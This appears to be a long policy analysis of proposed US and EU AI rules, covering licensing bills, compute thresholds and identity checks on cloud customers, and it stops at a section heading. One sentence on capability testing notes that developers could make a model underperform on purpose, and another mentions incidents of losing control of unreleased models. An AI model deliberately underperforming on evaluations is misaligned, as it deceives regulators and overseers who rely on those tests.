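*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations on a broader bill had stalled by late September. The draft would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan. Safety and consumer groups objected to giving up state laws in exchange for a federal bill. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked the Senate for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and continued freedom for states to go further.

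Two stronger proposals followed in December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced draft text for the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act a day later (both via Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two with a third bill, the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

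The MONITOR Act is a true licensing bill because it would bar developers from releasing advanced models without approval. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Private bodies supervised by the government, called independent verification organisations, would carry out the evaluations.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous model. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this emergency power as targeted at models that pose a serious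 and immediate danger.

The main proposals differ most in what a developer needs before it can release a model.

| Proposal | Models covered | Who tests | What a developer needs before release | Can the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (2025) | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | Participation in the programme | Only if the developer doesn't take part |
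| OpenAI's paper (June 2026) | The most capable models | CAISI | An evaluation, or a missed deadline | No |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | More than 10^25 FLOP, from developers with large revenue or research spending | A government agency or authorised private bodies | A test for four risks | Yes, for those risks |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Advanced models | Independent verification organisations | Government approval | Yes |
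| SAFE AI Act draft (December 2026) | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside the company | Compliance with federal safety standards | Yes |

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the Act's other duties would begin 18 months later, or in July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Open-weight models follow the leading closed ones closely, so a capability that worries Congress now could be freely available before the regular tests begin.

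None of these bills has become law. The SAFE AI Act has bipartisan support, but as of 4 December it was only a discussion draft. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of these bills will probably have to start again in the new Congress, which Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a narrower bill, would give the government early access to models but no power to approve their release. It would require developers of covered frontier models to let the National Security Agency examine them at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

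### Where approval favours incumbents

A regulator with few experts can leave companies waiting a long time for approval. In the simplest queueing model, applications arrive at random, reviews vary in length, and the regulator handles one at a time. If it can complete μ reviews a year and receives λ applications a year, the average time from application to decision is 1/(μ − λ) years. Suppose it can complete 12 reviews a year and five leading developers each submit two models a year. The average time is six months. If a newcomer then submits one model a year, the average rises to a year for everyone. If the newcomer had nothing else to sell, the wait would hurt it more than the leading developers.

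A deadline would shorten the wait, but its effect depends on what happens when the regulator misses it. Under OpenAI's proposal the model could then go on sale, so, as Khan points out, the rule would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. American drug law once had a similar problem. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. Instead of automatic permission, Khan suggests a limited extension, which would protect the review but lengthen the wait.

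More evaluators would help both sides. Khan estimates that the United States has about five frontier developers, few enough for the government to assess directly. She thinks government assessment might be quicker than building a private industry of assessors, and more independent than letting companies pay for their own assessments. But the number of reviews could grow quickly if every new version and internal use needed one.

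Regulators need leading developers' help to design tests, because those companies have much of the expertise and all of the strongest models. In its paper, OpenAI asks CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development. Khan warns that whoever defines such a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, and that a neutral law based on the industry's benchmarks would in effect let the industry set its own rules.

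Companies that help design a test can bias it in their favour without meaning to. If OpenAI and Anthropic helped to write a test of safeguards, they might assume that every developer monitors how customers use its model and closes abusive accounts. A company with a different approach, such as removing dangerous knowledge during training, could then be unable to pass even if its model were safe. Khan recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content.

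A licensing law like the MONITOR Act puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to win approval, so doubt counts against release. Anthropic's draft bill puts it on the government, which has to find an imminent danger to stop a release. Licensing is therefore safer when tests are poor, but it favours companies that can afford to produce more evidence. Suppose a test wrongly rejects one safe model in ten and its errors are independent. A startup with one safe model has a 10% chance of losing its only product, while a large developer with three has a 0.1% chance of losing all of them.

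OpenAI's paper promises to reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law", but Khan thinks the promise lacks a mechanism. She compares the required evaluations and audits to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier tier. The burden on the startup depends on where the threshold is set and who pays, and the paper specifies neither. Public funding for a newcomer's first evaluation would remove part of that burden, but not the delay or the risk of refusal.

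If a regulator finds a danger after approving a model, a company that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A careful regulator would therefore want stronger evidence before approving an open-weight release, and might refuse one that it would have allowed as a paid service. This caution is sensible, but it would also help companies that keep their weights private, which include OpenAI and Anthropic.

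**Limits on growth.** The SAFE AI Act would, according to Hashim and colleagues, let CAISI require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or the resources used to develop them. Ordinary licences don't set such limits. If every company could at most triple its training compute each year, a challenger with a third of the leader's compute would stay a year behind for as long as the leader grew at the maximum rate. A fixed ceiling for everyone would let the challenger catch up. CAISI's choice between these limits could affect competition more than the cost of the tests.

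### What approval could stop, and what it would miss

These drawbacks are easiest to justify when a company has not looked for a danger or has a reason to ignore it. *Certified Safe* describes how a drug company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections in 1937 that contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The company had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody tested it for toxicity until patients had died. A compulsory test could reveal that an AI model gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and a regulator could then delay the release until the developer added safeguards.

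Voluntary caution can't be relied on in the same way. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos, but a competitor with an equally capable model could have decided differently. ARI's joint letter argues that companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) similarly supports independent monitors inside AI companies and argues that only a law could make all companies accept them.

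Approval would miss dangerous models that fall outside the law's definition. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used a specialised drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules. It found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. A licensing law for large general-purpose models would not cover such a system, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest separate, more targeted rules for it.

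A company could also use a dangerous model without releasing it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so internal use needs no permission. A dishonest employee could then misuse the model, or a thief could copy it. The SAFE AI Act covers internal use, but its evaluators could examine only the models they knew about. *Certified Safe* therefore urges better ways to track and detect large uses of computing power. Without them, a developer could train in secret and escape the rules its honest competitors obeyed.

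Foreign developers are the largest gap in a licensing system. The United States can ban a Chinese company from selling an unapproved model to American customers, but it can't stop the company from publishing the weights abroad, where criminals can download them. If that model had the same dangerous capability as an American startup's, refusing the startup a licence would do little to prevent misuse and would still remove a competitor to OpenAI and Google.

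Approval can be worthwhile even if a foreign model catches up within months, as long as defenders can use the time. Three months may be enough to repair the worst software flaws that a model like Mythos finds. That would help much less against a new pathogen, because governments need far longer to develop a vaccine and produce enough of it.

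## Compute, spending and revenue thresholds

Most of the licensing bills would cover only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois have the same kind of threshold. The threshold determines which developers must pay for tests and paperwork, and which dangerous models the rules don't cover. Some laws add a revenue threshold to spare small companies, though a company's revenue doesn't indicate what its models can do. Training compute does, but it is becoming less reliable.

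### How to estimate training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. It needs the number of parameters, which are the weights that training adjusts, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. This gives a simple formula:

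training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 in the American state laws. A model trained on the same data would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the American threshold.

An outsider can check the estimate by counting chips. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, training the model above would take about 19,000 of these chips ten weeks, or longer in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed. A developer could hardly hide a training run of that size from the company renting out the chips.

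The count is less clear for some newer designs, such as "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose such a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the parameters in use, which is below the EU threshold, and 9 × 10^25 for all of them, which is above it. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that the rules don't specify which parameters to count.

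Lawmakers also have to decide which stages of training count toward a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act counts generating artificial training data and fine-tuning, which adapts a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the compute used. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report estimates that later stages take 10 to 20% of the total in newer models. They also ask whether a developer should count a failed run that it has to repeat. A company just above a threshold would have reason to prefer counting rules that put it below.

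### Who the laws cover

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can avoid most of these duties by showing that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk, for example because it has many users. Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy.

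The American state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The laws' revenue test affects only the duties of "large" developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A startup that trains a model above the compute threshold therefore still has some duties, such as publishing a report on each new model. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework.

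| Law | Training compute | Who has the heaviest duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Any provider above the threshold, plus those the Commission designates | Depends on severity | Not compulsory |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional |
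| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | Optional |
| Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | Compulsory |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Great American AI Act of 2026, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, would burden newcomers less than these state laws by exempting developers with revenue of $50 million or less, even if they train models using more than 10^26 operations.

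The number of models above each threshold is growing quickly. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model officially reported above 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2, and estimated that a handful of others, including GPT-4, had also passed it. No developer had officially reported passing 10^26. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25, according to Longterm Wiki. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. If the count is growing steadily from the June 2025 figure towards that forecast, about 60 models are now above the EU threshold of 10^25. The largest training runs probably exceed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the full text of the Bengio assessment.

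There are far fewer developers than models, because one company may train several models a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier firms at five to ten in 2025.

### Why a compute threshold can spare small firms

Compute costs money, so a high threshold exempts anyone without a large budget. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, and that a 10^26 run cost ten times as much. A startup that adapts an existing model for dentists spends far less. Belfield (2024) adds in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only a few companies can afford frontier runs, once or twice a year each, and that compliance would be a small fraction of their costs.

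Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger training runs. He accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms made such runs unnecessary.

Cheaper chips also weaken the exemption. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost about $19 million after four years, so more firms could afford to cross the threshold. Smaller developers would then take on duties even though a model of a given size would be no more dangerous than before.

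### How progress erodes a threshold

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement halves every h months, a capability that first took C₀ operations takes the following amount after t months:

C(t) = C₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take 1.25 × 10^25 after two years and 1.6 × 10^24 after four. The compute needed falls below even the EU threshold in a little over two years.

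The halving time is highly uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between six and eight months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a 2024 estimate of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and notes that sources disagree by an order of magnitude. The most recent original estimate, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), has a best guess that the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Californian research institute MIRI, gives an even faster rate, equivalent to a halving time of two months.

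| Assumption | Halving time | Compute needed after two years | After four years | Time until it falls to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of Tadepalli's interval | 14.3 months | 3.1 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^24 | 4 years |
| Eight-month halving | 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| Fast end of Tadepalli's interval | 4.5 months | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^22 | 1.2 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 3.6 months | 10^24 | 10^22 | 1 year |

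The four-year figures in the bottom rows assume that very fast progress continues, which is doubtful. But even under the slow estimate, a threshold of 10^26 would not measure danger well for long. At the eight-month rate, and with chips also getting cheaper, a capability that costs $70 million would cost about $300,000 four years later.

Small developers may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. In the paper's experiments, the transformer reduced the compute needed about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If this pattern holds, some of the measured progress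 is available only to developers who can afford large runs. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to frontier models requires a long extrapolation.

Developers also differ in skill. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach a given capability. One developer might need 10^26 FLOP where another needs 1.6 × 10^24, a gap as large as four years of progress at the eight-month rate. If the leading companies are the efficient ones, a compute threshold could exempt their small models while covering equally capable models from less efficient newcomers.

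### Keep the threshold or lower it

In the earlier example, a model able to help design a pathogen at first needs 10^26 FLOP to train. If that requirement halves every eight months, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP after four years to keep covering the same capability. Under the formula, a model with 70 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens would then have to comply. Training it would cost a little over $1 million at 2024 prices, which a startup, a well-funded university or a group that publishes open weights might be able to afford. If a safety assessment cost another $1 million, the total cost of the project would nearly double.

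Heim and Koessler recognise this dilemma and see reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Lawmakers could raise it if tests showed that today's large models were safe, or if society became better at stopping attacks. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wants to preserve governments' ability to halt AI development and argues that the threshold must fall as efficiency improves. He concedes that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Monitoring would have to become very intrusive well before then. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which broadly favours such controls, also warns that they can centralise control over the technology.

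A threshold could instead move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest existing model. This would spare challengers any duties as long as they stayed well behind the leaders, but it would also stop covering models as dangerous as those it once covered. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate the threshold would rise 25-fold in two years. Meanwhile the compute needed for the pathogen model would fall eightfold, so the ratio between the two would grow 200-fold.

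The EU already faces a choice about whether to raise its compute threshold as models improve. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission may amend the threshold to keep up with the state of the art. Heim and Koessler see this as a reason to raise the threshold as the frontier advances. That would relieve smaller European developers, but a model that was worrying in 2024 can still do harm after better ones exist.

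### Distillation and compute at the time of use

Distillation lets a developer train a model with much less compute by using the outputs of another model, the teacher, as training data. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. At the same ratio, a model distilled from the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model would need only 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, well below every threshold, though a frontier model may not compress as well. The EU would also count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, but this is usually small compared with the compute used to train the teacher.

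Fine-tuning an open-weight model takes even less compute, typically less than 1% of that used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Someone who removes a model's safeguards this way does almost none of the computation that the thresholds measure.

A model can also perform better after training if it uses more computation for each answer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before replying. It outperformed other frontier models in mathematics and coding, and its results improved with more time per problem. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

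Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning, better prompts and similar techniques can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the upper end, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26. A criminal who needs one good answer might pay for the extra computation, even though it is expensive for a company that answers millions of questions a day.

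*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that using more computation when running a model stops improving performance at some point unless researchers find ways to use the extra, so a model at the level of GPT-4 couldn't make good use of 100,000 times more. Very heavy use would also need a large cluster of chips, which a government might be able to monitor. But counting this computation toward the legal threshold would be awkward, because the same model could then be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

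### The case for compute thresholds and the case against

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter but admit that it is crude. More compute makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction usually brings new capabilities, and new capabilities usually bring new risks, but each step holds only roughly. Their case is mainly practical. A regulator can know the compute before training begins, a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the developer's secrets, and a developer can't reduce it without weakening the model unless its methods improve. They would use a threshold to trigger notification, testing and a few precautions, such as protection against theft. Any further safeguards would depend on the test results.

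Hooker doubts that anyone knows where to set the threshold. None of the policies she examined justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Researchers can forecast how a model's error in predicting text will fall as compute grows, but they have a poor record of forecasting when a particular ability will appear. President Biden's 2023 order, for example, set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequences. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, had already used six times that much compute without posing a clearly different risk from earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

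She also shows that small models have improved fast. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes as much compute to train as one with 80 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens.

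Later evidence supports Hooker's view that the link between compute and capability can change quickly. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening to be gradual, yet o1 appeared the same year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, by doing more of the work after the main training run. However, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that advances at the frontier still come mainly from more compute, and that developers' special techniques matter more for making capable models small and cheap.

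Together these findings suggest that compute thresholds are reasonably good at identifying the developers likely to reach a new capability first, but poor at tracking that capability as it spreads. This weakness is acceptable in a law that only requires early warning from leading developers, but not in one meant to keep a dangerous capability away from criminals.

### Other ways to decide who is covered

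A law could apply to any model that shows a dangerous capability in a test, which is much closer to the actual worry. But tests come too late to protect a model during training, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the results. Developers could also make a model underperform on purpose. The cost to small firms depends on who has to test. If every developer does, a university would pay for a test that a compute threshold would have spared it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if the law covers only developers who have found a danger, developers have a reason not to look for one. Tests therefore work better after an inexpensive first filter, such as a compute threshold, than as a replacement for it.

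Another idea is to base thresholds on "effective compute", which adjusts the compute count for better algorithms. In principle, this would keep thresholds from weakening as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it for now, because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it and checking it could expose a company's methods.

A revenue threshold is easy to check and directly protects small businesses, but revenue is a bad measure of danger, since a laboratory with rich investors and no customers can train a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies based on their spending. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one.

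The table applies some of these tests to four invented developers, assuming that each offers its model in both Europe and the United States.

| Developer | EU AI Act | State laws | Great American AI Act draft | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $10 billion revenue, $5 billion research spending | Full duties | Full duties | Covered | Covered |
| Rich startup: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $20 million revenue, $1.5 billion research spending | Full duties | Some duties | Exempt | Covered |
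| Ordinary startup: 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, $20 million revenue, $100 million research spending | Full duties | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| University group: 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, no revenue, $2 million research spending | Lighter duties, unless the Commission designates the model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

The ordinary startup fares worst under the EU's law. The spending test gives the most sensible result for the two startups, because the rich one can afford to comply. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 combines tests, covering a developer only if it has both a large training run and either high revenue or high research spending. This protects small firms but creates more ways for a dangerous model to fall outside the rules.

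Ball and Ramakrishnan argue more broadly that duties should attach to the company as a whole. A developer can cause harm without releasing a dangerous model, for instance if a foreign government steals one of its training methods or an employee sabotages its security. Several small models working together may also be as dangerous as one large one. Under their approach, a company would regularly report any major new capabilities it had found, and nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as new or how to add up its training compute. Spending patterns also change more slowly than training methods, so lawmakers would need to revise a spending threshold less often.

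A company might try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. American banking and labour law already have tests for when to treat related firms as one, and the split would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

Cheap dangerous models are a much harder problem for this approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the largest companies would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and say they have no very good answer. Strict limits on possessing and using such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They think heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be justified in any case, and it would place no burden on small developers.

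## Identity checks on customers who rent computing power

A compute threshold works only if somebody notices when a developer crosses it. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which bill by the hour and so already know roughly how much computation each customer uses. Under a know-your-customer rule, these companies have to check who their customers are, and may also have to report or refuse some of them. Checks on people who use a finished model are a separate control. A small developer has much less to do under such a rule than under a licensing law. But the rule also gives cloud companies some influence over who can train a model, and several of the largest own or fund AI developers.

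### From the first order to a refusal

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) adapted customer identity checks from banking. Their scheme would apply to customers who use at least as much computation as it took to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.

The cloud company first collects proof of incorporation, a list of directors and the details of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it. It compares these with government registries and asks in general terms what the computing is for.

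The provider then tracks how much computing power the customer uses, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A threshold of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be close to outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4. If the provider assumed that its chips ran at full speed, a customer with 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach that threshold in about 17 weeks and trigger the first warning after about eight. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the identity check would lose access.

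The provider keeps a record of everyone it has served or refused above the threshold, and reports customers who fit a government-defined "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim's suggested warning signs include ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. The last sign might expose a hostile government's secret project, but it would also fit a startup trying to overtake OpenAI.

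Finally, the government could order a provider to pause or end its service to a customer. Egan and Heim see this as the main advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, but a seller cannot recall a chip it has shipped. They oppose a ban on all Chinese customers, which they think would lose American cloud companies business and encourage China to rely on its own technology. They prefer refusing service only to organisations on the Entity List, a US government trade blacklist.

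### American rules before November 2026

The United States first planned identity checks as a defence against hackers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, because attackers were renting American servers. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers and those customers' owners. A second part of the rule, which came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, would have required a report whenever a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

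The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction behind the reports on AI training, but the 2021 order on identity checks remained in force.

Customer checks entered American law through the controls on chip exports. In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased its policy on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and Macau but attached conditions. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the seller has to describe how the buyer will stop forbidden users from reaching the chips remotely. The rule's text in the Federal Register also requires the seller to give the government, before the chips leave the United States, a list of remote users who are based in China, Russia, Iran or several other places, or whose parent company is.

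In May the department confirmed that it considers a chip buyer's parent company as well as the buyer's own address. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes the guidance, which requires a Chinese company's subsidiary to have a licence for advanced chips even if it operates in, say, Germany.

None of this stopped a Chinese company from renting chips that somebody else owned. The department had decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In early November 2026 the Chinese AI developer Moonshot was reportedly still looking for Nvidia chips to rent in Europe, as Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access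 to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, described. ("Neoclouds" are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.)

### The remote-access rule

On 19 November 2026 a new rule narrowed this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, said it wants to prevent companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule covers customers based in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo, and customers whose ultimate parent company is based in one of these places.

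Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must get any licence required. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs one if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chips to supply such customers with more than a set amount of computing power. In American export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, and deliberately avoiding the facts doesn't exempt a seller. A chip seller therefore has to ask a data centre about its tenants, and the data centre has to find out who ultimately owns them. An operator that later takes on a large Chinese tenant may also need a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale.

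Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing access to future chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever the final customer is. It exempts qualifying recipients with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need.

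The limit is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. At 40% of full speed, they would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations and two months to perform 1.6 × 10^24. The rule limits speed, whereas Egan and Heim would count total operations. A patient customer could therefore stay below the rule's limit and still train a substantial model.

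Within days of the rule, Moonshot gave up a plan to use a data centre in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that by early December the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud deals that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. The firm expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them in foreign data centres. The rule has disrupted business, but it is too early to know how much it has slowed research.

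The rule is also poorly targeted at misuse. It treats a Chinese hospital and a Chinese military contractor alike if they rent enough chips, and it doesn't cover American criminals. Its purpose is to limit what companies from rival states can do, and any protection against cyberattacks or biological weapons is a by-product.

### What the checks can stop

Identity checks work best against a customer who needs thousands of connected chips at once. Few companies can supply that many, and Egan and Heim point out that orders of this size usually involve negotiations with a sales team. A sanctioned company would struggle to place such an order under its own name. Even if a check failed to stop a customer, the records would help investigators after an attack.

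One obvious way to evade these checks is to rent through a shell company, which exists mainly to hide its owners. If five partners each hold 20% of a company, none of them reaches the 25% ownership threshold, and the provider has to work out who is really in control. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American law requiring companies to disclose their owners would help. The law took effect in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States. Egan and Heim also suggest that officials investigate some customers themselves, which is practical while there are only a few very large customers.

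A customer can also split its work across several clouds to stay under a limit. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers broke theirs into smaller ones, and Congress eventually made this a crime. Four unconnected clouds with no other Chinese customers could each rent 500 H100s to the same Chinese company without reaching the November limit. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centres", which network their machines to work as one, but these clouds' data centres would not be linked.

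Splitting the training of one large model across cloud companies is slow, because the chips constantly exchange results, and connections between data centres are much slower than those inside one. Splitting is easier for work that divides into independent pieces, such as generating training data. Cloud companies could detect more of this splitting by comparing customer lists, but antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing them. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method that would let two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest.

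Companies that use their own chips have no cloud provider to check their identity. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of extending the scheme to hardware sellers and to large companies' own data centres. If lawmakers left these out, a startup renting from Google would have to identify itself, while Google could train a larger model on its own chips without such a check.

Identity checks on cloud customers also miss smuggled chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be about a million chips. Part of their evidence is that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Much of that gap is not due to smuggling, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records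 where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. The high average price of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia is better evidence that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Like compute thresholds, identity checks miss dangerous models that need little computing power. Egan and Heim accept this, because a threshold low enough to catch such models would bury officials in reports. Identity checks could therefore help the government find an unknown frontier developer, but they would seldom catch a small group adapting an open-weight model. (Some governments also use chip controls to slow foreign developers of open-weight models.)

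### When refusing a customer is cheaper than checking

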